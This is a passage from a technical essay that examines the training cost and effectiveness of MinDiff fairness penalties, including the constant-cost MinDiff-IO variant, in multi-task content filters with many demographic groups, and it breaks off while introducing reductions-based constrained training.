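Some teams cannot easily add a penalty because their software has no place to insert one. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi designed their toolkit to support corrections before, during and after training. But the version they deployed measures fairness before and after training, and its only built-in correction changes the training data. They chose these stages mainly because LinkedIn's machine-learning platform already let outside code run at those points.

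Ownership can also be an obstacle. Atwood and colleagues point out that different teams in an organisation may own the classifiers behind a single decision. No team can then train on the final decision, because each controls only part of it. Each team can still add penalties to its own classifier, but every team needs group-labelled data to do so. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi say companies should tightly control access to such data and use it only to measure and reduce bias. If 100 classifiers belonged to different teams, arranging that access could take more work than the training.

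A team must also maintain whatever it adds. Beutel and colleagues call simplicity and maintainability core requirements. Each penalty in the standard design is simple, but when a system has hundreds of data streams, a fault in any of them can distort training.

Maintenance matters more when a team retrains often. Production teams commonly retrain on fresh data at regular intervals, as Vasudevan and Kenthapadi describe, so they have to process the extra examples each time. The method also adds more training time in absolute terms when the original model is slow to train. A sevenfold increase turns a ten-minute run into 70 minutes and a two-day run into two weeks.

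### Objections that cheaper training would not answer

Bakalar and colleagues at Meta call fairness constraints and penalties "often unwise" because these methods reduce a model's performance and can hide the cause of a problem. The cause may be too little training data, missing or badly measured features, or a poorly chosen target, none of which a penalty can repair. Computing cost isn't the main reason the team gives for avoiding these methods.

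Google's results partly support this view. For one group, switching to a small neural network narrowed the gap more than any fairness method did, but closing most of the remaining gap required a fairness method.

Bakalar and colleagues also object to comparing false positive rates at all, because obviously harmless posts affect the rates. Suppose two groups each write 100 acceptable comments that are hard to judge, and a filter wrongly removes 20 from each group. The first group also writes 900 birthday greetings and similar messages, and the second writes 1,900. The filter removes none of these. The false positive rates are 20/1,000 = 2% and 20/2,000 = 1%. The first group's rate is twice as high, although the filter made the same number of mistakes on each group's hard comments.

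Production teams prefer to compare posts that score right at the removal threshold. If 90% of these posts from one group really break the rules but only 70% from another do, the filter is stricter with the second group. The team then looks for the cause.

Beutel and colleagues saw a similar difficulty but kept using false positive rates. They compared the rates among items with similar average scores from human raters, so that the items were of similar difficulty. In their data, one group had more acceptable items close to the policy limit, which explained only part of the gap in false positive rates. The comparison requires several ratings per item, which the team could afford for only a small fraction of its data.

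A team that accepts Meta's objections would not use MinDiff even if it required no extra training. The amount of extra training matters only to teams that have already decided to equalise false positive rates.

### Slower or impossible?

The limit depends on how long a training run takes and how soon the team needs the next model. Suppose an ordinary run takes four hours and training time grows in proportion to the batch. With three tasks and four groups, the batch is 7 times larger, so a run takes 28 hours. That is fast enough for a team that retrains every week, but a team that retrains every day would have to pay for more machines. With 100 tasks and two groups, the batch is 101 times larger and a run takes 404 hours, or about 17 days, which is too long for either team on the same hardware.

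Tuning the penalty strength adds to the training time, although a team may not need to repeat the tuning for every new model. Trying ten strengths at 28 hours each takes 280 hours, or nearly 12 days if the team runs them one at a time.

In these examples the method is slow and expensive, but a team with a large enough budget could still use it. A team cannot use the method at all if it has no group labels or cannot change the training procedure, and more computers would not solve either problem.

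Atwood and colleagues call the standard design "unworkably slow" for their filter with many rules and give no results for it. They conclude that existing methods are sometimes impossible to apply. They don't say how many hours a run would have taken, on how many machines, or how soon the product needed a new model. Their experience shows that a team at one of the world's largest technology companies did not find the standard design worth running at that scale, but we can't tell from it how many tasks make the design impractical.

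Other published accounts give little information about the cost of training with a fairness penalty. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi chart the computing resources that LinkedIn used for training, scoring and measuring fairness, but not those needed to correct a model during training. Bakalar and colleagues and The Alan Turing Institute give no training costs. Atwood and colleagues report the speed of their other training runs, but only relative to an undisclosed baseline. A team can estimate the added training time for its own system by timing a few hundred steps with and without the extra streams, then scaling the difference up to a full run.

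## How can the added cost be kept constant?

Atwood and colleagues modify MinDiff so that all tasks share one set of examples and each training step applies the penalty to only one group. With both changes, a step needs the same number of extra examples whether the system has three tasks or a thousand. But the changes also alter what the penalty measures and how often it applies to each group, which matters more in some systems than in others.

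### One set of examples for every task

The true label for the whole system, Y, is 1 if a comment is positive for at least one task and 0 if it is negative for all of them. The standard penalty for task t compares comments that are negative for that task (Y_t = 0). *Task-overconditioning* compares comments that are negative for every task (Y = 0):

$$R^{O}_{t,m} = \mathrm{MMD}\big(\hat{Y}_t \mid Y=0,\,G_m=0\,;\;\; \hat{Y}_t \mid Y=0,\,G_m=1\big)$$

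The loss still contains one penalty for each pair of task and group:

$$L_{\text{MinDiff-O}} = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m=1}^{G} R^{O}_{t,m}$$

The insult penalty can now use only comments that are harmless in every respect, not just free of insults. This restriction lets every penalty use the same set of comments. The network scores each comment for all tasks in one pass, and every score now enters a penalty.

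Each group now needs two streams in total instead of two per task, so the batch size is B + 2nG. With B = 128, n = 32, 100 tasks and two groups, the batch has 128 + 128 = 256 examples, which is twice its original size instead of 101 times.

The shared set may also take less work to label. If a rater who knows all the rules judges a comment acceptable, that single judgement is enough to label it negative for all 100 tasks, whereas separate streams need a judgement for each task.

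However, the overconditioned penalty no longer covers comments that break one rule but not another. Suppose the identity-attack classifier wrongly flags ordinary insults, and does so more often when they mention one group. The standard penalty counts these errors, but the overconditioned penalty doesn't. This does no harm if the forum only hides comments, because it should hide the insults anyway. But if the forum also bans authors for identity attacks, it will wrongly ban them more often when their insults mention that group, and nothing in the loss corrects this.

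The shortcut doesn't work for false negative rates, because that penalty requires positive examples. Almost no comment is positive for all 100 tasks, so the tasks would have no comparable set to share.

### One group at each step

*Group-interleaving* removes the remaining growth. At each step, the training program draws one group M at random and computes the penalties for that group alone:

$$L_{\text{MinDiff-IO}} = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^{O}_{t,M}$$

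(Atwood and colleagues omit λ and the sum over tasks from the last term, but their description implies both.) Each step uses only two streams, so the batch size is B + 2n = 192, which is 1.5 times the original and the same as for a single task and a single group.

The table gives calculated figures for the system with 100 tasks and two groups. The last row shows another way to keep the batch small, which is to leave the standard streams unchanged and draw one task-group pair at random at each step.

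| Design | Extra examples per step | Growth factor | Penalties per step | Average steps per penalty for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MinDiff | 12,800 | 101 | 200 | 1 |
| Group-interleaving only | 6,400 | 51 | 100 | 2 |
| Task-overconditioning only (MinDiff-O) | 128 | 2 | 200 | 1 |
| Both (MinDiff-IO) | 64 | 1.5 | 100 | 2 |
| One random pair | 64 | 1.5 | 1 | 200 |

Drawing random pairs saves as much computation as MinDiff-IO, but training would reach each pair only once in 200 steps. In TensorFlow's worked example, one pass over the data takes about 76 steps, so most pairs would get no correction during a pass. Sharing the examples lets every task receive a penalty at every step.

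Either change can save more, depending on the system. For the comment filter, with three tasks and four groups, the standard factor is 7. Task-overconditioning alone lowers it to 3, group-interleaving alone lowers it to 2.5, and using both again lowers it to 1.5.

### What still grows

The number of extra examples per step is constant, but each step still computes one penalty per task. That computation only matters for a very small network. If the network from the comment experiment had 1,000 tasks, scoring the 64 extra examples would take about 8 million multiplications, and computing the penalties would require about 3 million kernel values.

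The training program must also keep two streams ready for every group, even though it reads only one pair at each step. Even so, at 5,000 examples per stream, the system with 100 tasks and two groups needs 20,000 stored examples instead of 2 million.

The saving in computation also assumes that one network handles all the tasks. If each classifier has its own network, every network has to score the shared examples separately. With two groups, task-overconditioning leaves each network's growth factor at 2, and group-interleaving lowers it to 1.5. Teams with separate networks would benefit mainly from preparing one set of examples instead of a hundred.

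### A proof for classifiers that never fire together

Atwood and colleagues want equal false positive rates across groups for the final decision. They can't penalise that decision directly, so they penalise each classifier separately. They prove that this is enough when no two classifiers flag the same comment. In that case, equal rates for each classifier on the all-negative comments guarantee equal rates for the whole filter.

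The proof takes two steps. The filter hides a comment when at least one classifier fires. If two classifiers never fire together, these events exclude one another and their probabilities add up. For either value g of group membership:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G_m=g,\,Y=0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(\hat{Y}_t=1 \mid G_m=g,\,Y=0)$$

Overconditioned fairness makes each term on the right the same for g = 0 and g = 1, so the two sums are equal, and so are the filter's false positive rates.

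Atwood and colleagues assume that no two classifiers fire on the same comment. They call this very restrictive, since a comment can be toxic, insulting and an identity attack all at once. But the proof uses only acceptable comments (Y = 0), so comments that really break several rules don't affect it. It is enough that no acceptable comment triggers two classifiers. Even this condition is hard to meet, since a harmless comment containing the word "gay" could easily trigger all three classifiers in the filter.

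The standard task-level penalty doesn't give the same guarantee, even when the condition holds. For example, 1,000 baseline comments and 1,000 comments from a group might each contain 900 acceptable comments and 100 insults. If the identity-attack classifier wrongly flags 18 comments in each thousand, its false positive rate is 1.8% for both. But the 18 could all be acceptable comments in the baseline and all be insults in the group. If the insult classifier makes no false positives, the filter then wrongly hides 2% of the baseline's acceptable comments and none of the group's. Task-overconditioning would detect this difference, because it compares only the acceptable comments.

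A filter can also be fair when its classifiers are not. Suppose one classifier wrongly flags 3% of a group's acceptable comments and 1% of the baseline's, and another does the reverse. If no comment is flagged by both, the filter hides 4% of acceptable comments in both the group and the baseline. The overconditioned penalty would still push both classifiers to change, possibly reducing their accuracy, even though the final decision is already fair.

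### How overlapping errors break the guarantee

When classifiers do flag the same comments, the filter can be unfair in the way shown in the earlier table of wrongly flagged comments, even if every overconditioned penalty is zero after training. Suppose two classifiers each flag 10% of acceptable comments in both populations, but they flag the same comments in the baseline and different ones in the group. The filter then hides 10% of acceptable comments in the baseline and 20% in the group. Each penalty compares scores for a single task, so none of them measures the overlap between classifiers.

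For two classifiers, the filter's rate is the sum of their rates minus the share of comments that both flag. If each classifier's rate is the same across groups, any difference in the filter's rate between groups comes from the overlap.

Such differences can be larger when there are more tasks. The filter's false positive rate can be as low as the highest rate of any one classifier, if all the errors fall on the same comments, or as high as the sum of the rates, if the errors never overlap. With 100 classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.1% of acceptable comments, the filter could hide anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of them. The penalties don't prevent two groups with identical rates on every task from being, in principle, at opposite ends of that range, though nobody would expect a real system to be so extreme.

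Training rarely makes the groups' error rates exactly equal, and the small gaps that remain also add up across classifiers. Suppose each of 100 classifiers wrongly flags 0.02% of a group's acceptable comments and 0.01% of the baseline group's, and the errors don't overlap. A filter that hides every flagged comment would then hide 2% of the group's acceptable comments and 1% of the baseline group's.

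When one network scores all the tasks, a developer could also penalise the overlap. Subtracting each task's threshold from its score and keeping the largest result gives one number per comment, which is positive exactly when the filter hides the comment. Applying an MMD penalty to that number would target the final decision, with one penalty per group and no more examples than before. Atwood and colleagues don't report testing this variant. Training might be slower or less stable because the gradient reaches only the task with the largest result for each comment.

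### Do fair parts usually make a fair whole?

Two groups can have the same average chance of a yes on each decision but different chances of getting at least one yes across several. One of Dwork and Ilvento's examples shows that this can happen even when the decisions are made independently for each person. Everyone in one group has a 75% chance of a yes. In the other group, half the people are certain of a yes and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. After two decisions, 93.75% of the first group have at least one yes, but only 87.5% of the second, where more of the yeses go to people who already had one. In a comment filter, the second group would be one whose false positives cluster on a few kinds of comment, such as those with reclaimed slurs. Fewer of its comments would be removed overall, but the same ones would be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

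Dwork and Ilvento treat this failure partly as a technicality, since the second decision brings the individuals' chances closer together. They are mainly interested in individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances, and they find a case in which the "or" rule preserves it. If a combination of classifiers is fair and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of one yes, it stays fair when another fair classifier is added that also gives everyone at least a 50% chance. A filter that wrongly hides a few percent of acceptable comments is far below that threshold.

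Evidence from a working product is more encouraging. Wang, Thain and colleagues (*Practical Compositional Fairness*, 2019) studied recommender systems at Google that rank items by multiplying several predictions, such as the chance of a click and the expected satisfaction. To measure fairness, they took pairs of items from two groups where users had clicked only one, and checked how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. In a large production system with three components, it did so 58.6% of the time when the clicked item came from one group and 74.1% when it came from the other, a gap of 15.5 percentage points.

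The researchers first adjusted the components' existing scores to simulate fair ones. Correcting any one component left a gap between 0.07 and 0.13, and correcting all three lowered it to about 0.02. They then trained the components with an MMD penalty like MinDiff's. On somewhat different data, penalising a single component left a gap of at least 0.067, and penalising all three separately left a gap of 0.013.

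Atwood and colleagues cite this work as a reason to correct classifiers individually. It supports them only by analogy, because it tested three components whose scores the system multiplies, while the filter outputs "yes" if any of up to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions is "yes".

In the same paper, a test on artificial data suggests when the approach fails. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 items for each of two groups, scored them with two components, and measured the gap in how prominently each group appeared in the ranking (its exposure). When the components were independent in both groups, matching the groups' scores on each component reduced the gap from 0.53 to about 0.04. In a second dataset, items from one group that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other, and the same correction reduced the gap only from 0.54 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction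 to this negative correlation, but they introduced it in only one group, so the groups also differed in how their components were related. The filter has the same weakness, since two groups can have equal rates on every task but unequal overlap. In the production system, where correction worked well, most components were positively correlated.

How a system combines its predictions matters too. In *From Models to Systems*, Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) argue that the "or" rule describes recommendations poorly, because it implies that one good quality is enough to make an item useful. They prefer a weighted sum, with weights that may differ between groups of users, and show that fair models can still serve one group worse if the system uses the other group's weights. Their objection doesn't apply to a content filter, which hides a comment for a single violation, but their remedy could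 be adapted to one. They measure the outcome of the whole system and search for better weights without looking inside the models. A filter has no such weights, but its developers could search for better classifier thresholds in the same way.

More recent surveys have not settled the question. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the way fairness guarantees combine across several systems "little-understood". *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) says the problem is especially hard when the parts handle different kinds of data, such as text and images. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that a bias analysis has to cover the whole system. A team using MinDiff-IO therefore needs to measure the filter's own false positive rate for each group after training.

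### When too few examples are negative for every task

The shared set contains only comments that are negative for all tasks, and these can be rare. If each task has a positive rate p and the labels are independent, the share of usable comments is (1 − p)^T for T tasks. With 100 tasks, about 37% of comments are usable at a positive rate of 1%, but only 0.6% at 5%. To find the 5,000 examples per set that TensorFlow mentions, a team would have to search about 13,700 labelled comments from a group at the 1% rate and 845,000 at the 5% rate.

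Labels in a content filter are rarely independent, however. Insults are often toxic as well, so violations fall on fewer comments and more comments are usable. A comment is usable if it breaks no rule, so if 90% of a group's comments are acceptable, 90% are usable, however many rules the forum has. Atwood and colleagues say that scarcity of usable examples has not been a problem in practice where positive labels are rare, but warn that the method may stop working where they are common. That is more likely in systems whose labels aren't violations. If nine labels describe what a customer will buy and each applies independently to 20% of customers, only 13% of customers are negative for all nine.

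A very small set of records with group labels can make the penalty counterproductive. In *FRAPPE* (2023), researchers ran MinDiff on the Adult census data with group labels for only 0.1% of the training records, a few dozen people. The gap in false positive rates disappeared on the training data but kept growing on new data as training continued, so a team monitoring only the training penalty would have thought the method was working.

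### What it costs to take turns

Atwood and colleagues say that the interleaved loss is the same in expectation as the loss that includes every group. If each group has the same chance of selection, this is true only up to a factor of G:

$$E\Big[\sum_{t} R^{O}_{t,M}\Big]=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{m=1}^{G}\sum_{t} R^{O}_{t,m}$$

With G groups, the average penalty is 1/G as strong as before, so with 24 groups it is one twenty-fourth as strong. Multiplying λ by G restores the strength. This factor does not change a trade-off curve that covers a wide enough range of λ, but it distorts a comparison of the two methods at the same λ. Each new group also weakens the correction for the existing groups unless the developer raises λ.

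Even if λ is raised, each group receives a penalty only once in G steps on average, and with random draws the wait can be much longer. With 24 groups, as in the Alan Turing Institute's study, a particular group has a 1.4% chance of going 100 steps without one. Between penalties, training on the ordinary loss and on other groups' penalties can undo part of the last correction. Going through the groups in a fixed or shuffled order would avoid the long waits without extra computation. Atwood and colleagues expect training to settle at a solution of the same objective, but don't prove it.

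The other way to fit many groups into 64 extra examples is to take fewer from each. With 24 groups and two streams per group, that leaves 1.3 examples per stream, and the MMD estimate becomes almost pure noise with a strong upward bias. Interleaving keeps 32 examples in each sample, so each group's MMD is estimated less often but without losing quality. This seems the better choice for MMD.

### Would a mask for each task save as much?

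The tasks could also share one stream of comments with known group membership, even if some comments are positive for some tasks. The network would score each comment once, and a mask would then exclude it from the penalty for any task where it is positive. For example, an insult that is not an identity attack would count towards the identity-attack penalty but not the insult penalty.

This would take nearly the same amount of computation. If 5% of comments are positive for each task, 34 comments contain about 32 negatives on average. The group and baseline streams then add 68 examples instead of 64, and with interleaving the growth factor is 1.53 instead of 1.5. The factor depends on the task with the fewest negatives, not on the number of tasks, because each stream must supply enough negatives for that task. If half of the comments are positive for that task, each stream must supply 64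 comments and the factor is 2.

When positives are common, masking discards far fewer labelled comments than using an all-negative set. At a 5% positive rate and 100 independent tasks, each penalty can use 95% of the stream, whereas only 0.6% of the comments would qualify for the all-negative set. But masking needs a label for every task, or at least a mask that also leaves out unlabelled comments, so a single judgement that a comment is acceptable is not enough for the whole stream.

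Masking also corrects a different kind of unfairness. It gives the standard task-level penalty, which includes comments that break other rules, so it matches the final decision less closely than a penalty on the all-negative set. Masking suits systems in which each prediction has its own consequences. For a filter that only hides comments, the all-negative set is the better target if it contains enough comments.

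Masking is possible for false negatives, but it takes a lot of computation. Each penalty needs comments whose true label is positive, so at a positive rate of 5%, a set must contain 640 comments to supply 32 of them. Even with interleaving, the growth factor is 11. At a positive rate of 1%, it is 51, the same as for 100 separate streams with interleaving, so the shared stream saves no computation.

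Existing software supports part of this. *Generalization communities*, a notebook.community code notebook on constrained training, computes the false positive rate from the negatively labelled part of one shared dataset, which is effectively a mask. TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.keras.MinDiffModel* accepts an optional weight for each example in a penalty, and a weight of zero would exclude the example. But the library treats every penalty as a separate application with its own data and runs the model again for each one, so 100 penalties over the same examples would require 100 passes. To get the saving from either masking or task-overconditioning, a team would have to write a custom loss that scores the examples once and computes all the penalties from those scores.

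Atwood and colleagues don't compare their method with masking, so there are no measurements of which method gives the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The calculation does show that scoring each example once and using the result for every task it suits keeps the added computation constant as the number of tasks grows. The all-negative set isn't needed for this.

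## What have the tests of the constant-cost method shown?

Atwood and colleagues presented MinDiff-IO, the version with both changes, at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning and tested it in two experiments. On public comments, it gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as standard MinDiff. On the content filter of a real product, where standard MinDiff was too slow to run, it reduced the differences in false positive rates and trained at 86% of the original speed. The experiment on comments did not time the two methods, so neither experiment compares them on both results and speed.

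### Public comments with three tasks and four groups

Civil Comments is a public collection of online comments that crowd workers marked for seven kinds of incivility. For part of the collection, they also recorded which identities each comment mentions. Atwood and colleagues used that part, with the comment filter's three tasks and the same four groups as before (Black, gay or lesbian, female and transgender).

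The network was very simple, with one hidden layer of 64 units. It received each comment as 1,000 word counts, with several words sharing each count and no information about word order. Each model trained for 25 passes over the data.

The researchers compared three designs. Two made a separate prediction for each task, one corrected with standard MinDiff and the other with MinDiff-IO. The third, which they call direct remediation, predicted a single combined label that is positive if a comment breaks any of the three rules. For each design they varied λ, trained five models at every value, and plotted fairness against accuracy. They measured fairness as the gap in false positive rates between a group and the baseline, and accuracy as ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable comment.

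For all four groups, the designs with separate predictions gave better accuracy at a given level of fairness than the single combined classifier. The curves for MinDiff and MinDiff-IO were similar, both for the final decision and for each of the twelve task-group pairs. Atwood and colleagues judge this from plots with 95% confidence intervals. They do not quantify any difference or report a statistical test.

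### How much does the similarity prove?

Five runs per setting are enough to detect only fairly large differences. The difference between two five-run averages is statistically significant only if it is at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation across runs. A small loss from MinDiff-IO could easily go unnoticed at any one value of λ, though a loss on all twelve pairs would probably be visible in the plots.

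The three classifiers surely flag many of the same comments, and the proof that fair classifiers make a fair filter does not cover that case. The method still worked about as well as standard MinDiff, which makes the result useful.

This is a fairly mild test of task-overconditioning. If nearly every insult and identity attack is also toxic, the non-toxic comments are almost exactly the comments that break none of the three rules, so the toxicity penalty hardly changes. The identity-attack penalty changes more, because it no longer covers ordinary insults. Its curves were also similar, which is better evidence than the toxicity result. But Atwood and colleagues report no run on these comments with only one of the two changes, so a loss from one could have cancelled a gain from the other.

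The kernel setting may also have made the two methods look more alike. The paper lists a Gaussian kernel "weight" of 1.0. If this is the length l in the kernel formula, it is well above the range of 0.1 to 0.5 that Prost and colleagues found to work best. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so with l = 1 even scores of 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0.37, and the penalty is close to twice the squared difference between the two average scores. It then mostly misses differences in spread, which MMD was supposed to catch. In the earlier example with baseline scores of 0.5 and 0.5 and group scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty drops from 0.77 at l = 0.1 to 0.0003 at l = 1. The comparison is still fair because both methods used the same setting, but both penalties may have mostly missed differences in spread.

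### Why not train on the combined label?

Direct remediation also takes little computation. Its single combined label leaves only one task, so the system needs one penalty per group, however many rules it has. Alternating between groups would keep the computation constant as the number of groups grows. The main experimental reason to correct the separate classifiers instead is that direct remediation produced weaker results.

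However, the two designs also differ in their training labels. The combined classifier is trained only on whether a comment is unacceptable, while the labels for the other three also identify which rule it breaks. That extra information could make them more accurate before any correction. Three corrected classifiers did better than one, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from where the penalty applies and how much from the more detailed labels.

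### A product filter with two groups

The second experiment used Google's product filter with between 10 and 1,000 rules. Before correction, two groups had false positive rates well above the baseline. Atwood and colleagues keep the uncorrected system's values confidential and give every result as a multiple of them.

| Method | Training speed | Average precision-recall area | FPR ratio, group 1 | FPR ratio, group 2 |
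|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard MinDiff | too slow to run | – | – | – |
| MinDiff-O | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MinDiff-IO | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that break a rule, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is a common measure of accuracy when violations are rare.

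The most encouraging result of the experiment is that both FPR ratios fell for the final decision, in a system with at least ten classifiers and possibly hundreds. The penalties act on each rule separately, so overlapping errors could in principle have left the filter as unfair as before. It isn't clear from the published figures why the ratios didn't fall further. The individual classifiers may still have been unfair, or they may have been fair while their errors overlapped differently in the two populations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the false positive rate for each rule, which the paper doesn't include.

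### How fair did the filter become?

A ratio of 0.65 in the table means that the ratio of the group's false positive rate to the baseline's shrank to 0.65 times its original value, not that the group's rate was 0.65 times the baseline's. How close the result is to equality depends on the original ratio, as these calculated examples show.

| Original FPR ratio | Group 1 with MinDiff-IO | Group 2 with MinDiff-IO |
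|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 4.15 |

If group 1 started at a ratio of 2, the correction cut the excess over an equal rate by 70%. If it started at 5, the correction cut the excess by 44%, and the filter still wrongly removed the group's acceptable items more than three times as often. For group 2, the cuts were 34% and 21%, so that group remained clearly worse off in both cases.

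The ratios also don't show who gained. In Beutel and colleagues' product classifier, one group's ratio improved only because errors on everyone else rose. Without the separate error rates behind each ratio, we can't tell whether that happened here too.

The 4% loss of accuracy is an average over all the rule classifiers. In a filter with 100 equally accurate classifiers, the average would be 4% if every classifier lost 4%, but also if eight lost half their area and the other 92 lost nothing. The difference would matter to a team that relies on a few important rules. The paper reports fairness for the filter's final decision, but accuracy only for the individual classifiers.

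The two versions of the method did about equally well. MinDiff-IO was slightly better for group 1 (0.65 against 0.66) and slightly worse for group 2 (0.83 against 0.79). Atwood and colleagues don't report repeated runs or error bars for this experiment, so these differences could be chance. They could also arise because taking turns between two groups halves the average penalty, and the researchers don't say whether they raised λ to compensate. They also report only one setting for each method, which makes this comparison weaker than the curves for the public comments.

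### What the speeds imply

MinDiff-O trains at 0.60 of the original speed, so each step takes 67% longer (1/0.60 ≈ 1.67). MinDiff-IO trains at 0.86 of the original speed, so each step takes 16% longer. If the number of steps stays the same, a ten-hour run would take 16.7 hours with MinDiff-O and 11.6 hours with MinDiff-IO.

The smaller number of groups explains only part of that saving. Taking turns reduces the groups in each step from two to one, which should halve the added time to about 33%, but the added time fell by three quarters.

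Spare capacity in the hardware might account for the difference. With the batch sizes in TensorFlow's worked example, MinDiff-O adds extra examples equal to 100% of an ordinary batch, and MinDiff-IO adds 50%. If the machines could process extra examples equal to 34% of an ordinary batch without taking longer, the added time would be 66% and 16%, almost exactly what Atwood and colleagues measured. The match may be luck, since they don't report their batch sizes or hardware. Another possible cause is that the program had fewer streams to read at each step. Either way, a team with different machines shouldn't expect the same ratio.

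The timings also allow a rough estimate of training time for the standard design, which would need a separate set of examples for each rule. If the 67% increase for one shared set grew in proportion to the number of rules, and one network handled them all, the ten-hour run would take about 77 hours with 10 rules, 28 days with 100 and nine months with 1,000. It is therefore plausible that standard MinDiff was unworkable if the filter had 100 rules or more. With ten rules, many teams could have waited three days for at least one run, which would have provided the missing comparison.

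Total training time depends on the number of steps as well as the steps per second. With MinDiff-IO, the penalty switches between groups from one step to the next, so training might need more steps before the model converges. The paper does not report how many steps each method needed in the product filter.

### What the experiments did not measure

Atwood and colleagues claim a significant training speedup on two datasets but give speeds for only one. They ran both standard MinDiff and MinDiff-IO on the public comments, so they could have timed both methods there. With twelve task-group pairs and TensorFlow's batch sizes, the batch would grow sevenfold under the standard design and by half under MinDiff-IO. The network was so small that other overheads might have hidden part of the difference, but timing both methods would still have given the first direct measurement of it.

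They also timed the product filter at only one size, so the claim that the added computation stays constant as tasks and groups increase rests on counting examples, not on timed runs. The count is simple and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure whether the corrections remain as effective. Neither experiment included more than four groups, and the product filter had two. With 24 groups, each would get a penalty at about one step in 24, and nobody has shown that this is often enough.

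Atwood and colleagues compared only versions of MinDiff, apart from the combined classifier and the uncorrected filter. They acknowledge this, and suggest that future work compare MinDiff-IO with other methods for equal opportunity and try the same two changes on other in-training methods. They also didn't compare MinDiff-IO with simpler ways of saving computation, such as keeping the standard streams and drawing one task-group pair at random at each step.

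The researchers name two limits of the method. All-negative examples are scarce when violations are common, and the method doesn't correct for combinations of groups, such as in comments about Black women. The researchers left these combinations out because very few of their examples had more than one group label.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of MinDiff-IO, a detailed criticism of it, or a report of its use in another system between 2024 and late 2026. Atwood and colleagues don't say whether the product adopted the corrected filter.

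One later paper, *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023), shares several authors with the original workshop paper. It cites the method as evidence that MinDiff scales easily to multiple groups and tasks, but doesn't test it. Elsewhere it cites the same workshop paper, together with Dwork and Ilvento, for the warning that correcting each component might not make the whole system fair. Both readings are reasonable, because the computation scales well but the fairness of the final decision still has to be checked.

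A year after the original paper, its first author used the same public comments in another study. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) built toxicity classifiers from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They used standard MinDiff for the version trained on the model's internal representations. They had only one task, so sharing examples between tasks would have saved nothing. Taking turns between groups could still have helped, since they measured false positive rates for 15 groups. But their training loss has a penalty for only one group, and they don't mention MinDiff-IO.

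Their measurements do bear on how far the 2023 result generalises. In the earlier experiment, the simple word-count network had large gaps for comments that mention Black or gay people and small gaps for those that mention women or transgender people. With the PaLM 2 representations and no correction, the FPR ratio was 0.90 for comments that mention Black people, 1.13 for gay or lesbian people, 1.05 for women and 1.63 for transgender people. The largest ratio was 2.24, for comments that mention Muslims relative to those that mention Christians. The two papers use different measures of unfairness, and perhaps different baselines, so we can't compare the figures directly. But the groups most in need of correction seem to depend on the classifier, and trade-off curves from a network that uses 1,000 word counts may not carry over to a language model.

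Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) tested standard MinDiff on the same collection in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*. They asked language models whether each comment was toxic and which of five religions it mentioned, then used MinDiff and two other methods to train small classifiers on the answers. Across five datasets, the fairness methods generally gave better trade-offs than a baseline that mixes an uncorrected classifier's answers with the most common answer. These results from outside Google support MinDiff itself, but the test on comments again had only one task and included neither of the changes that keep the training cost constant.

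Xian and colleagues' design may also make those changes less necessary. The language model doesn't change during training, so it needs to process each comment only once, and the extra examples for the penalty pass through a network with at most one hidden layer. Even a much larger batch would then add little computation compared with running the language model.

Google's public software doesn't help teams that want to try MinDiff-IO. TensorFlow (2020) last updated its MinDiff library on March 6, 2023, nearly five months before the workshop, and has since archived it. The release notes, reproduced in Safety CLI's *tensorflow model remediation*, list support for several MinDiff penalties in one model but don't mention task-overconditioning or group-interleaving.

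## Do other ways of constraining training escape the growth?

Developers choose the strength of a fairness penalty in advance, without knowing how small a gap it will produce. They can instead set the largest gap they will accept, such as false positive rates within one percentage point of the average, and let the training procedure find the strength that achieves it. Each such limit is a constraint, and a system with T tasks and G groups still has T × G of them. Depending on the method, more constraints can require more examples in each step, more training runs, or just a few more stored numbers.

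### Retraining with new weights

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, leave the training program itself unchanged and run it many times. Theirs is the exponentiated gradient method that the Turing Institute's researchers tried on Mastercard's data. It gives every constraint a *multiplier*, which is a price for breaking it, and repeats four steps:

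1. Convert the current multipliers into a cost for each possible prediction on each training example.
2. Train a new classifier that minimises the total cost.
3. Measure how far this classifier breaks each constraint.
4. Raise the multipliers of broken constraints and lower the others.

For example, suppose 80% of all comments are acceptable, and 10% of all comments are acceptable ones from one group. If the multiplier for "this group's false positive rate is too high" is 0.05, wrongly flagging one of the group's acceptable comments has a weight of 1 + 0.05/0.1 − 0.05/0.8 ≈ 1.44. Wrongly flagging any other acceptable comment has a weight of 1 − 0.05/0.8 ≈ 0.94, and missing an abusive comment still has a weight of 1. Training the next classifier therefore puts more emphasis on avoiding false positives in the group.

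The result is a mixture of the trained classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each prediction. Two identical comments can then get different decisions, which would be hard to defend on a forum. To get a single classifier, Agarwal and colleagues also suggest trying a grid of multiplier values and keeping the best result. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they call prohibitive. At ten values per dimension, the two grids would take 1,000 and 1,000,000 training runs.

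### How many training runs?

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the loop needs at most this many rounds:

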